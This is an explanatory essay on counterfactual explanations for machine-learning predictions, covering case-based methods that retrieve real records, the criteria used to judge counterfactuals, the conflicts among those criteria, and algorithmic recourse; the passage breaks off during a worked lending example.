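# Good Counterfactual Explanations and Case-Based Ways to Find Them

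## What a counterfactual explanation is and how cases come into it

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give another output. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Most methods search among invented inputs for one that changes the output. Case-based methods start by searching records of real events, such as past loan applications, for a similar input with a different outcome.

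Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, introduce the subject with an imaginary app called DeepDrink. A man at a party wants to know whether he can drive home. The app has his physical details, and he tells it how much he has drunk, when he started and what he has eaten. It predicts that he is over the limit. If he asks why, the app can point to a factual case, someone with a similar profile whose breath test also came out over the limit. Or it can point to a counterfactual case, someone with his profile who drank the same amount over a longer time and came out under. The counterfactual case gives him something to act on, because it suggests that he may be under the limit too if he stops drinking for half an hour.

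Keane and Smyth set two possible counterfactual cases beside the driver's own data:

| Feature | The driver | One feature changed | Four features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Result | Over | Under | Under |

Both people on the right were under the limit, so both are counterfactuals to the driver. Keane and Smyth call the one with a single change good and the other bad, because a man who learns that a woman on a full stomach was under the limit after three hours cannot tell which of the four differences mattered.

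### The definition and the sentence form

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "over" and "under". A feature is an attribute that describes an input, such as weight or drinking time. The query is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. Guidotti's (2022) survey, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, defines a counterfactual explanation for a classifier b and a query x as an input x′ such that b(x′) ≠ b(x) and the difference between x and x′ is minimal. Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open. It can mean the fewest features changed or the smallest overall distance, and the input that changes the fewest features may not be the closest overall. In practice, "counterfactual" refers both to x′ and to the list of differences that a person reads. If a bank refuses a customer who earns $12,000 a year and has other debts, x′ is a hypothetical customer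 who earns $15,000 and has none, and the explanation is those two changes.

The term "counterfactual" comes from philosophy. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a counterfactual as a conditional whose "if" part is false and whose "then" part describes how the world would have been had it been true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned such conditionals into a standard form for explaining automated decisions: the model returned score p because variables V had values v₁, v₂ and so on; if V had instead had values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed constant, the model would have returned score p′. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.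 They take the idea of the closest possible world from the philosopher David Lewis, so the explanation should ideally describe the smallest change to the facts that produces the other result.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model, so it can be true even when the model is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly explains his belief, although star signs have no bearing on honesty. Likewise, DeepDrink's advice to wait another half hour helps the driver only if the app has learned something true about how bodies clear alcohol. Chou and colleagues conclude from their review that counterfactual algorithms designed to work with any model are not based on a formal theory of causation and may present spurious correlations as causes.

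Wachter and colleagues had a legal motive. They argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but that a person could still learn why a decision went against them, contest it, or find out what to change, without anyone disclosing the model's internals. European law has since moved somewhat closer to their position. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, though the wording does not make counterfactuals compulsory.

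A semi-factual, a lesser-known relative of the counterfactual, explains a prediction by describing a change that would leave the outcome the same. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a farmer whose model predicts a grass yield of 23 tons. A factual explanation could be that a past week with similar weather and fertilizer yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual could be that twice the fertilizer would have yielded 28 tons. A semi-factual could be that the yield would still be 23 tons even with twice the fertilizer. Knowing this might save the farmer some money and reduce river pollution.

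### Finding a counterfactual by search

The usual way to produce a counterfactual is perturbation: change the query's feature values, ask the model for its output, and go on until the output flips. Wachter and colleagues do this with the machinery that trains neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs fit the data. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the x′ that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

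λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the wanted output, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the query and the altered input. The left-hand term is zero when the model gives x′ exactly the wanted output, and it grows with the square of the difference between the two outputs. The right-hand term penalizes distance from the query. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

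To see why λ matters, suppose a lender's model scores an applicant at 0.2 and the target is 1. The unchanged application has a loss of 0.64λ, because the miss is 0.8 and the distance is zero. An altered application that scores 0.9 and lies at distance 2 has a loss of 0.01λ + 2. With λ at 1, the unchanged application has the lower loss, 0.64 against 2.01, but returning it would explain nothing. With λ at 10, the altered application has the lower loss, 2.1 against 6.4. So Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target.

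The most common strategy for finding counterfactuals is to minimise a loss. By a count of the table in Guidotti's survey, thirty explainers use optimisation and twenty use heuristic search, which makes whatever local change lowers a cost function at each step. Only four draw counterfactuals from real instances.

A query usually has more than one counterfactual. Any input on the other side of the model's decision boundary, which separates one class from another, is a true counterfactual to the query. Keane and Smyth give the example of a loan system that offers a separate counterfactual for every $10 added to a salary. The same applicant may be able to cross the boundary by borrowing less or paying off a debt. The search can also return different results from different starting points, because it can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than those near it but not the best overall.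 Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the others as a varied set of explanations. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) calls this the "Rashomon effect", meaning that one prediction has several different explanations, all of them true, and someone has to choose among them.

Some of the answers are also nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race, which the dataset coded as 0 or 1. They then searched for the changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. The search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1 but kept the same crude distance measure, the search gave one student a grade average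 of 8.4 and another −1.6. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back into a sensible range. Both repairs depended on a person who already knew what a student's record looks like, because the loss contains no such knowledge beyond what the designer builds into d.

The problem is worse with images, where the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people barely notice but that make a network assign the image to another class. Wachter and colleagues themselves concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the starting point.

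### Reasoning from cases

A record of something happening shows that it is possible, which is the attraction of case-based reasoning, an older approach to AI. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar situation and reusing what one knows about it. For example, a physician recalls an earlier patient with the same important symptoms and starts from that patient's diagnosis. A financial consultant remembers a company that was in similar trouble to a loan applicant and recommends refusing the loan.

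Aamodt and Plaza divide the process into four steps. The system retrieves the most similar case from its store, the case base. It reuses that case's solution for the new problem and revises the solution if it fails a test. Finally, it retains what it has learned as a new case. General knowledge of the domain may support every step, but the system relies mainly on specific past cases.

Such a system has always been able to explain a prediction by citing a precedent. Traditionally the precedent is a nearest like neighbour, a stored record close to the query and in the same class. For example, a customer who was refused a loan might be told that an earlier customer with the same salary, who asked for the same amount, was also refused. The natural counterfactual is the nearest unlike neighbour, the stored record closest to the query in a different class. To find it, the system measures the distance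 from the query to every record in the other class and returns the closest, so it needs no loss function. Researchers in case-based reasoning had long known about nearest unlike neighbours, but Keane and Smyth found few who had seriously considered them as explanations. Earlier work that did use them in explanation mostly used them to judge how confident a prediction could be, given how close the query was to the decision boundary.

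The class stored with a case can differ from the model's prediction for it. For example, the table might record a drinker as under the limit when the app, given the same data, would wrongly place them over it. That record would be information about alcohol but wouldn't explain the app, because a counterfactual has to flip the model's own prediction. A careful method therefore runs the retrieved record through the model before showing it to anyone.

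Aamodt and Plaza might have hesitated to call counterfactual methods "case-based". They considered a typical case to be richly structured, and they used the term "instance-based" for reasoning over plain lists of feature values, as most counterfactual methods do. The label fits better with the second trait they considered typical of case-based systems, adapting an old solution to new circumstances. Some of the methods that follow adapt old counterfactuals in this way.

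### One model predicts, a case base explains

The models that most need explaining are usually neural networks and other opaque systems rather than case-based ones. A case base can help explain them only if the two are connected. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call this pairing a twin system. For example, a network learns to predict house prices from size, location and number of rooms, and is paired with a case base built from the same sales. When the network prices a new house, the system retrieves similar houses with known prices from the case base and uses them as the explanation.

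Cases must be similar in the features that affect the network's predictions, so in the classic twin the designers extract a weight for each feature from the network and use these weights to search the case base. One early technique computes a feature's weight by setting the feature to zero, measuring how much the network's output changes, and averaging over the training data. Keane and Kenny's definition also requires the network and the case base to run separately, with the network making the predictions and the case base providing the explanations. This excludes the many hybrids in which a network only prepares features for a case-based predictor. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that met the definition, describing 21 distinct systems, the earliest from 1999.

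Keane, Kenny and colleagues later widened the definition to include counterfactuals. For tabular data, the case-based method they describe needs only the predicted class for each input from the network, not its weights. They concede that this is always approximate, and that the method is arguably "just 'getting by'" on very little information about the model. It also needs the training records, which pure perturbation does not.

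Twins of either sort explain after the fact. A neighbouring house gives a buyer reason to think the price is reasonable, but it does not show how the network calculated it. Keane and Kenny add that this kind of explanation depends on an accurate network, on weights that reflect what the network does, and on users who know enough about houses to see how the neighbour resembles their own.

### Native, endogenous and exogenous counterfactuals

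Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, distinguish native counterfactuals from synthetic ones. A native counterfactual is a real record used unchanged, such as a nearest unlike neighbour. A synthetic counterfactual is a constructed input. It is endogenous if every feature value in it occurs in some real record, and exogenous if the method may make values up, for instance by interpolating between existing ones. An exogenous counterfactual might tell a seller that a house would sell for more with 2.32 bedrooms, to use their example. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses "endogenous" more loosely, for any counterfactual that draws on real data, including retrieved neighbours.

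*Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023) makes the usual criticism of exogenous counterfactuals, that they may break known relations between features and so describe things that could not exist. Endogenous counterfactuals can have the same problem, because the definition requires each value to occur in the data but doesn't require the values to occur together. If the records include a house with one bedroom and another with five bathrooms, a method that takes one value from each will describe a one-bedroom house with five bathrooms, which nobody has built. Only a native counterfactual comes with evidence that all its values have occurred together.

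A native counterfactual can still be a poor explanation, even though it is a real record. The nearest unlike neighbour may be far from the query, or differ from it in so many features that it helps the reader no more than the comparison with a woman who had eaten dinner helped the driver. Whether case-based methods can work therefore depends on what makes a counterfactual good and whether real data can supply enough good ones.

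## The criteria for a good counterfactual and how each is measured

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by five properties. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output, proximate if it lies close to the query, sparse if it changes few features, and plausible if it describes something that could occur. A set of counterfactuals is diverse if its members suggest different changes. Many researchers also consider actionability, which is whether the person concerned could make the change, but judging this requires knowing about the person as well as the data.

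### Validity

Validity comes before the other criteria because a counterfactual that leaves the model's output unchanged explains nothing. The usual condition, b(x′) ≠ b(x) in Guidotti's notation, is enough when there are only two classes. With three or more, a designer has to decide whether x′ can be in any other class or must be in an intended class q, so that b(x′) = q.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, have a small example in which the two conditions come apart. A classifier chooses where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

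| Temperature | Friend likes climbing | Friend likes reading | Friend likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The classifier chooses the cinema for a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. "If it were hot" is a valid counterfactual under the looser condition, because it changes the output to the beach. Someone who wants to know why the classifier did not choose the mountain needs a different counterfactual, "if your friend liked skiing".

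Over n queries, validity is the share of counterfactuals that reach their intended class:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[b(x′ᵢ) = qᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. A model that predicts a number has no class to flip. For such models, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods, sets a target value and reports the average distance between that value and the model's new prediction.

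A method can score 100% on validity and still leave some people without an explanation if it returns nothing for the hard queries and the evaluator averages over the rest. Researchers therefore report coverage as well. Validity also holds only for the current model. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, describe a bank that tells loan applicants to raise their income by $8,000. By the time they return, the bank has replaced its model and refuses them again.

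### Proximity

A close counterfactual comes nearer to Lewis's closest possible world, and it usually leaves the person with less to change. To measure closeness, one needs a way to add hours to units of alcohol. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by a typical spread for that feature and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

This is an L1 or "Manhattan" distance, a sum of absolute differences. MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, which is the median of the records' distances from the feature's median. For example, if five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000, the median is $40,000. The distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $60,000, so the MAD is $10,000, and a raise of $5,000 counts as 0.5. If the top earner made $1 million instead, the MAD would still be $10,000, while the standard deviation would grow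 more than tenfold. The formula fails when more than half the records share one value, as easily happens with yes-or-no features, because the MAD is then zero.

Categories such as gender need a different rule. Brughmans and colleagues count a changed category as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. For a number that goes from a to b, they count |a − b| divided by the feature's range in the data. No feature can then contribute more than 1. Take the two counterfactuals to the driver who was over the limit, and suppose that the stored drinking times span 5 hours and the stored amounts 10 units:

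| Feature | One feature changed | Four features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0 |
| Drinking time | 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 | 2 / 5 = 0.4 |
| Gender | 0 | 1 |
| Stomach | 0 | 1 |
| Units of alcohol | 0 | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 |
| **Distance** | **0.1** | **2.45** |

The metric ranks the two as Keane and Smyth do, but 2 of the 2.45 points come from the categories. Changing a category counts as much as moving from one end of a numerical range to the other, so a man who drank the same amount over five hours would be closer to the driver, at 0.8, than a man who differed only in having eaten, at 1. The ranges depend on the most extreme records. If one odd record stretched the range of drinking times to 25 hours, the half-hour change would count as 0.02 instead of 0.1.

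The choice of distance formula can also decide which counterfactual is nearest. Suppose one candidate changes a single feature by 0.5 and another changes two features by 0.3 each. The first is closer by L1 distance (0.5 against 0.6), but the second is closer by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares (0.42 against 0.5). Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and knew of no user study that had established which metric best matches people's sense of distance. They also suggest reporting relative distance, which compares a method's counterfactuals with the nearest unlike neighbours already in the data.

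### Sparsity and the limit of two changes

Sparsity is the number of features on which x and x′ differ, also called the L0 or Hamming distance. Some researchers, including Furman and colleagues, instead report the fraction of features changed. With both measures, a lower number means a sparser counterfactual, so phrases like "low sparsity" are ambiguous.

Counting the changed features ignores how much each one changes. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse. A strict count also treats 80 kg and 80.1 kg as different, so Keane and Smyth consider letting values match if they are within 1% of each other.

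A short distance also doesn't guarantee few changes. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran several methods on 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. The datasets had 27 features on average. A version of Wachter and colleagues' method, which minimises a scaled L1 distance, changed 20.6 features on average. DiCE, which is designed to produce several different counterfactuals, changed 2.3 after an added step removed needless changes.

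The usual argument for fewer changes is that working memory is limited. Brughmans and colleagues cite psychological research that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. Keane and Smyth think the real constraint is how people learn categories, and they base their limit of two changes on that idea.

The research behind it is about how people sort things. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave students ten drawings of cartoon animals and asked them to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. The animals had angular or rounded heads, four or eight legs, spots or stripes, and short or long tails. Two of them were opposites in every respect, and each of the others differed from one of these two in a single feature. The students could easily have grouped the animals by overall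 resemblance, but every student sorted by a single feature, such as the number of legs. People largely kept doing this when the experimenters added more features and told them to use all of them. When the features were connected, however, people sorted by properties that went together, especially if they could see how one might cause another.

Keane and Smyth infer that people learning unfamiliar categories find single-feature differences easiest, and they define a good counterfactual as one with at most two feature differences. This definition goes well beyond the evidence. Sorting animals is a different task from learning from an explanation, and the experiments favour one feature, so the extension to two is Keane and Smyth's own. The exception for connected features also matters, because a smaller loan comes with smaller monthly payments, and a counterfactual that changes both may be no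 harder to follow than one that changes only one of them.

The two arguments also lead to different limits. If working memory were the only constraint, five changes would be fine. Keane and colleagues found that most researchers named no limit, and that the few who did gave limits ranging from one or two changes to between eight and thirty. The limit of two is best treated as a strict convention, useful for comparing methods, rather than a measured fact about people.

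### Plausibility

A counterfactual can change the model's prediction, lie close to the query and alter only one feature, yet still be absurd. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of advising a loan applicant to wait until the age of 140. Researchers cannot directly test whether an input could occur, so they measure how much it resembles the stored data.

The simplest measure is the average distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest records z₁ to zₖ:

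(1/k) Σᵢ d(x′, zᵢ)

Suppose this comes to 0.4. In a crowded part of the data, where neighbouring records lie about 0.1 apart, the counterfactual is a long way from anyone. In a thinly populated part, where neighbours lie 0.4 apart, it is quite normal. The local outlier factor takes this into account by comparing densities:

LOF(x′) = (average density around the k nearest records) / (density around x′)

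Density here is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the neighbours. The factor is about 10 / 2.5 = 4 in the crowded region, which marks the point as an outlier, and about 2.5 / 2.5 = 1 in the thin region, where the point fits in. Keane and colleagues recommend this measure, for now, for counting bad counterfactuals.

Another option is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A network trained on the stored records learns to rebuild similar inputs well. If A(x′) is the rebuilt version of x′, a large error ‖x′ − A(x′)‖² therefore suggests that x′ is unlike the data. Brughmans and colleagues use this error to guide one version of their method, which copies values from a real neighbour into the query. They note that the resulting mixture can have a larger error than either real record, as one would expect if the two records'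 values do not belong together. But the error also depends on the network's design and training, and an autoencoder sometimes rebuilds strange inputs fairly well.

A more recent approach estimates the probability density p of the data and reports log p(x′). Furman and colleagues do this with a normalizing flow, a network that learns to turn a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the distribution of the data. They estimate a separate density for each class that the model predicts. To score well, a counterfactual applicant whom the model would approve must therefore resemble other applicants it approves, not just applicants in general. With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 in the score means that the density is about a tenth as high.

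All four measure whether an input is typical, which is different from whether it is possible. A real person with an unusual life can score badly on density, although Brughmans and colleagues call an actual record plausible by definition. Distance to the nearest records can instead make an input look too plausible. The stored record nearest to a native counterfactual is that counterfactual itself, so with k = 1 the distance is zero unless the evaluator leaves it out. Keane and colleagues see some circularity in evaluating plausibility this way. If a method generates inputs from a learned distribution, it will tend to score well on a test of how well they fit that distribution, whatever people would think of the results.

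### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, looked for another fault, counterfactuals that exist only because of an accident of training. A classifier has to assign every possible input to a class, even where it had no training data, and its assignments there can be arbitrary, so a search may find such a counterfactual. They give the example of a physician whose diagnostic tool offers an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases, which they consider useless at best and possibly dangerous.

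A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training record without crossing the decision boundary. The model must correctly classify that record and put it in the same class as the counterfactual. A computer cannot check every point on a path, so the practical test uses a chain of inputs in which each is less than a small distance ε from the next and the model gives all of them the same class.

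One procedure measures how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a query. It finds the nearest correctly classified record of another class and samples many random points within that distance of the query. It keeps the points that the model puts in the other class and links them into chains. Points whose chain reaches the real record are justified. For the remaining chains, the procedure widens the search, one real record at a time, until each chain either connects to a record or stops growing. The risk for that query is n_U / (n_U + n_J), where n_U is the number of original points found to be unjustified and n_J the number found to be justified.

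Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest of three trees on a standard toy dataset, two interlocking half-moons of red and blue points. The model classified 98% of unseen points correctly. Near one blue query, however, it classified a small pocket as red even though the pocket contained no red training points. A counterfactual from that pocket would be valid and very close to the query but unjustified, and the problem would not show up in the model's accuracy. Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several real datasets, and most of the methods they examined did not separate them from justified ones. Keane and colleagues put the worst rate of unjustified counterfactuals at 36% for some methods.

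A justified counterfactual can still be implausible, so it needs to pass a plausibility test as well. If the boundary is a straight line, everything on the far side forms a single connected region, and one correctly classified record there justifies every counterfactual, including the applicant aged 140. Retrieval makes justification easy, because a correctly classified unlike neighbour serves as its own justifying record. Brughmans and colleagues start their method only from such neighbours.

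### Diversity

With several different suggestions, an applicant who cannot earn more can choose to borrow less instead. One simple score for a set of k counterfactuals is the average distance between its members:

2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ d(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)

This can give a high score to counterfactuals that don't differ in any useful way. "Earn $5,000 more" and "earn $50,000 more" may be far apart, but they are the same kind of advice. Amgoud and Cooper describe diverse counterfactuals as ones that refer to different attributes, which suggests counting features instead. For each pair of counterfactuals, one can divide the number of features that only one of them changes by the number that at least one changes. The two raises then score 0, while a raise and a smaller loan score 1. However, this measure ignores how large the changes are.

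A method can raise either score by adding a far-fetched suggestion. Diversity also reduces proximity somewhat, because only one member of the set can be the closest counterfactual unless there are ties.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a lender has refused only applicants who earned $35,000 or less and approved only those who earned $50,000 or more. The model's cutoff happens to fall in the gap, at $40,000, so the lender refuses a woman who earns $32,000.

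A search returns her own application with an income of $40,001. This counterfactual is valid, changes only one feature, and is almost as close to her application as a valid counterfactual can be. But it lies just over the decision boundary in a region with no data, so it scores badly on plausibility. The nearest unlike neighbour is a real customer who earns $50,000, has less debt and works in another trade. That customer is plausible, but is further away and differs from her in three features, so neither counterfactual is best on every criterion.

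The empty region also makes the closer counterfactual fragile. A line at $45,000 would fit the lender's records just as well. If the bank retrained its model and the line moved there, the woman could raise her income to $40,001 and be refused again, while someone like the real customer would still be accepted. The real customer's income of $50,000 may therefore be a safer target, but it overstates the present model's requirement by almost $10,000. The closer counterfactual describes that model better, because the model would accept her at $40,001.

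The criteria also conflict in practice. Brughmans and colleagues generated 160,000 explanations over 40 datasets and found that proximity and sparsity often go together, but both trade off against plausibility. Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods and found that none was best on every measure.

### Nine axioms and five kinds of counterfactual

Some combinations of requirements are impossible for any method. Amgoud and Cooper prove this by treating an explainer as a function that takes a query and returns a set of explanations. Each explanation is a set of feature values, such as "hot" or "freezing and skiing". They then state nine axioms that an explainer might satisfy:

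| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every query gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Queries in the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the query has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every input in the query's class has |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly those values, to anything else, always changes the class |
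| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the query lacks |
| Strong validity | Every input with those values belongs to a different class from the query |
| Weak validity | Putting those values into the query changes its class |

They identify seven sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy together. One set consists of success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility, and the outing example shows why they conflict. The classifier chooses the mountain for a climber on a mild day and for a skier on a freezing day. Equivalence requires both queries to get the same explanation, and feasibility allows that explanation to contain only values that both queries have. The queries have no values in common, so the explanation must be either empty, which breaks non-triviality, or missing, which breaks success.

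The axioms that can hold together lead to five kinds of counterfactual:

- A **global necessary reason** is a set of values that a class cannot do without. If it were not hot, the classifier would never choose the beach.
- A **sceptical necessary reason** works like this for one query. For a climber on a mild day, any other temperature would rule out the mountain, although a skier can get the mountain in freezing weather.
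- A **global sufficient reason** is a set of values that always rules a class out. Mild weather rules out the beach, whatever the friend likes.
- A **sceptical sufficient reason** also always rules the class out, but contains only values that the query lacks.
- A **credulous sufficient reason** changes the class of this query but guarantees nothing for others. For the reader on a freezing day, a liking for skiing would turn the cinema into the mountain. On a mild day the skier would still end up at the cinema.

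Amgoud and Cooper show that every explainer that minimises a distance produces credulous sufficient reasons, the least demanding of the five kinds. The differences between the query and a nearest unlike neighbour are also of this kind, as long as the model itself puts the neighbour in another class. Most work on proximity, sparsity and plausibility has therefore concerned how to rank candidates within this one kind.

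They think necessary reasons may suit people better, because these are short and cover every alternative value at once. They base this on general findings that people like concise explanations, and did not test it on users. Necessary reasons also do not always exist. The reader on a freezing day has none, because changing the temperature, the activity or both can still lead to the cinema.

Their analysis also shows that it is hard to prove that a counterfactual is the closest one. For a classifier written as a logical formula over yes-or-no features, it is quick to check that a given change flips the output, but checking that no closer change would do so is co-NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponentially longer as features are added. A case-based system avoids this problem by checking each record in its store and returning the closest, though a closer, unrecorded input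 may still exist.

### One closest world or all of them

In one respect, Lewis's account is stricter than the methods that draw on it. Under closest-world semantics, a counterfactual conditional is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest worlds where its "if" part is true. Most explainers return a single point. Ignatiev and colleagues instead build an explanation from every point that changes the class with the fewest possible feature changes:

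E = {x′ : b(x′) ≠ b(x) and d_H(x, x′) = d_min}

Here d_H is the number of features that differ, and d_min is the smallest number of features that must differ for the class to change. The explanation joins all the points in E with "or".

Their worked example has three yes-or-no features and can be read as a lending rule. The lender approves anyone who has either collateral or both a steady job and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has only a steady job. Adding either a guarantor or collateral would change the decision, so the closest-world explanation is "if you had a guarantor or collateral". A method that returns one point would include only one of these changes.

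For real models, the full list can be very long. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to compute it for the same 3,755 tree-ensemble predictions, allowing five minutes for each, and 428 runs did not finish. The completed lists had a median of 19 closest points and a maximum of 17,697. The counts are high partly because a feature can appear several times with different values. Even so, a method that minimises only the number of changes usually has many equally good answers.

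Ignatiev and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation, the conjunctive counterfactual, which consists of a change and a list of features that must stay as they are. In the lending example, adding a guarantor works only if the applicant keeps the job, while adding collateral works with or without the job or a guarantor. Both change one feature, so they score the same on proximity and sparsity, but the difference would matter to an applicant who might lose the job.

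The method finished on all 3,755 predictions, with a median time of half a second for tree ensembles. The median explanation changed one feature and held seven fixed. On average, 58% of the features were free to take any value without affecting the result, but only about 17% were for small neural networks. To give such guarantees, the method needs the model's internals in a form that a logic or optimisation solver can handle. The guarantee covers the model's output but doesn't ensure that the case is plausible, because the free features can take values that never occur together in real life.

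## Whether the suggested change can be made

A bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in another town. The statement might be valid and sparse, and many approved customers might come from that town, but it is not actionable, because nobody can change where they were born. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a person's ability to reverse a model's decision through changes they can make.

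A change can be plausible without being actionable. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a lender's data may include someone who resembles the applicant but has a higher credit score. The higher score is then plausible, but the applicant cannot change the score directly. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) also separates the two. It defines a counterfactual as feasible if it respects the limits on each feature and the causal links between features, and treats plausibility as a further merit.

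### Constraints and costs

Features differ in how they can change:

| Kind of feature | Example | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Birthplace | None |
| One-way | Age | Upwards only |
| Indirect | Credit score | Only through changes to other features |
| Controlled | Loan amount | Either way, within limits |

Some limits involve several features at once. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an account history, which cannot grow by two years unless the account holder also gets two years older.

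Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned such rules into a search problem. For a refused person x, they define the set of permitted actions A(x) and look for the cheapest one that flips the model:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists the change to each feature, x + a is the altered record, and +1 is the wanted decision. Fixed features cannot change, and education level can only stay the same or rise. An integer-programming solver either finds the permitted action that achieves +1 with the least effort or proves that no such action exists. The method works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff.

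Ustun and colleagues suggest two cost functions, both based on percentiles. One takes the largest percentile shift in any feature, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must move past a quarter of the population on at least one feature. The other assigns higher costs to changes near the top of the scale. For each feature, it divides the share of people above the old value by the share above the new one and takes the logarithm. Going from the 50th to the 55th income percentile reduces the share above from 50% to 45%, for a cost of ln(50/45), or about 0.11. Going from the 90th to the 95th halves it, for a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. By default, both functions treat a percentile of income as no harder to gain than a percentile of any other feature, although an expert can adjust the weights.

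Sometimes a person has no recourse. In one credit model, Ustun and colleagues traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead, so that a default stops counting after enough time has passed.

To find such cases for any type of model, Kothari and colleagues list every position a person can reach through permitted actions and run the model on each. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, 22% of the people refused by a logistic regression had no recourse, as did 31% of those refused by a random forest. But when Kothari and colleagues ran Ustun and colleagues' method on the logistic regression with only simple rules about direction and whole numbers, about 99% of people seemed to have recourse. DiCE, which could enforce some limits on single features but not the links between them, gave impossible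 advice to 42% of the people refused by a third model.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model instead. They generate counterfactuals during training and teach the model to rely less on protected features such as age. When some features could not change, valid counterfactuals then required changes that were 19% smaller on average. But they too set limits on each feature separately, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

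### The causal objection

Karimi and colleagues object to reading the differences between two records as a list of things to do. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves anyone who reaches $225,000. Applicants save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance.

| | Salary | Balance | Lender's total |
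|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Only the balance changes | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Only the salary changes | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| A $10,000 raise, with its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A standard search returns the second row, because an extra $5,000 in the bank is the smallest difference. The last row is slightly further from the applicant and changes two features instead of one. But the applicant only has to get the raise, because the extra $3,000 in savings follows from it. Karimi and colleagues count only the changes the applicant has to make, divide each by the feature's range, and find that the raise is about half as large a change as the extra savings in the second row.

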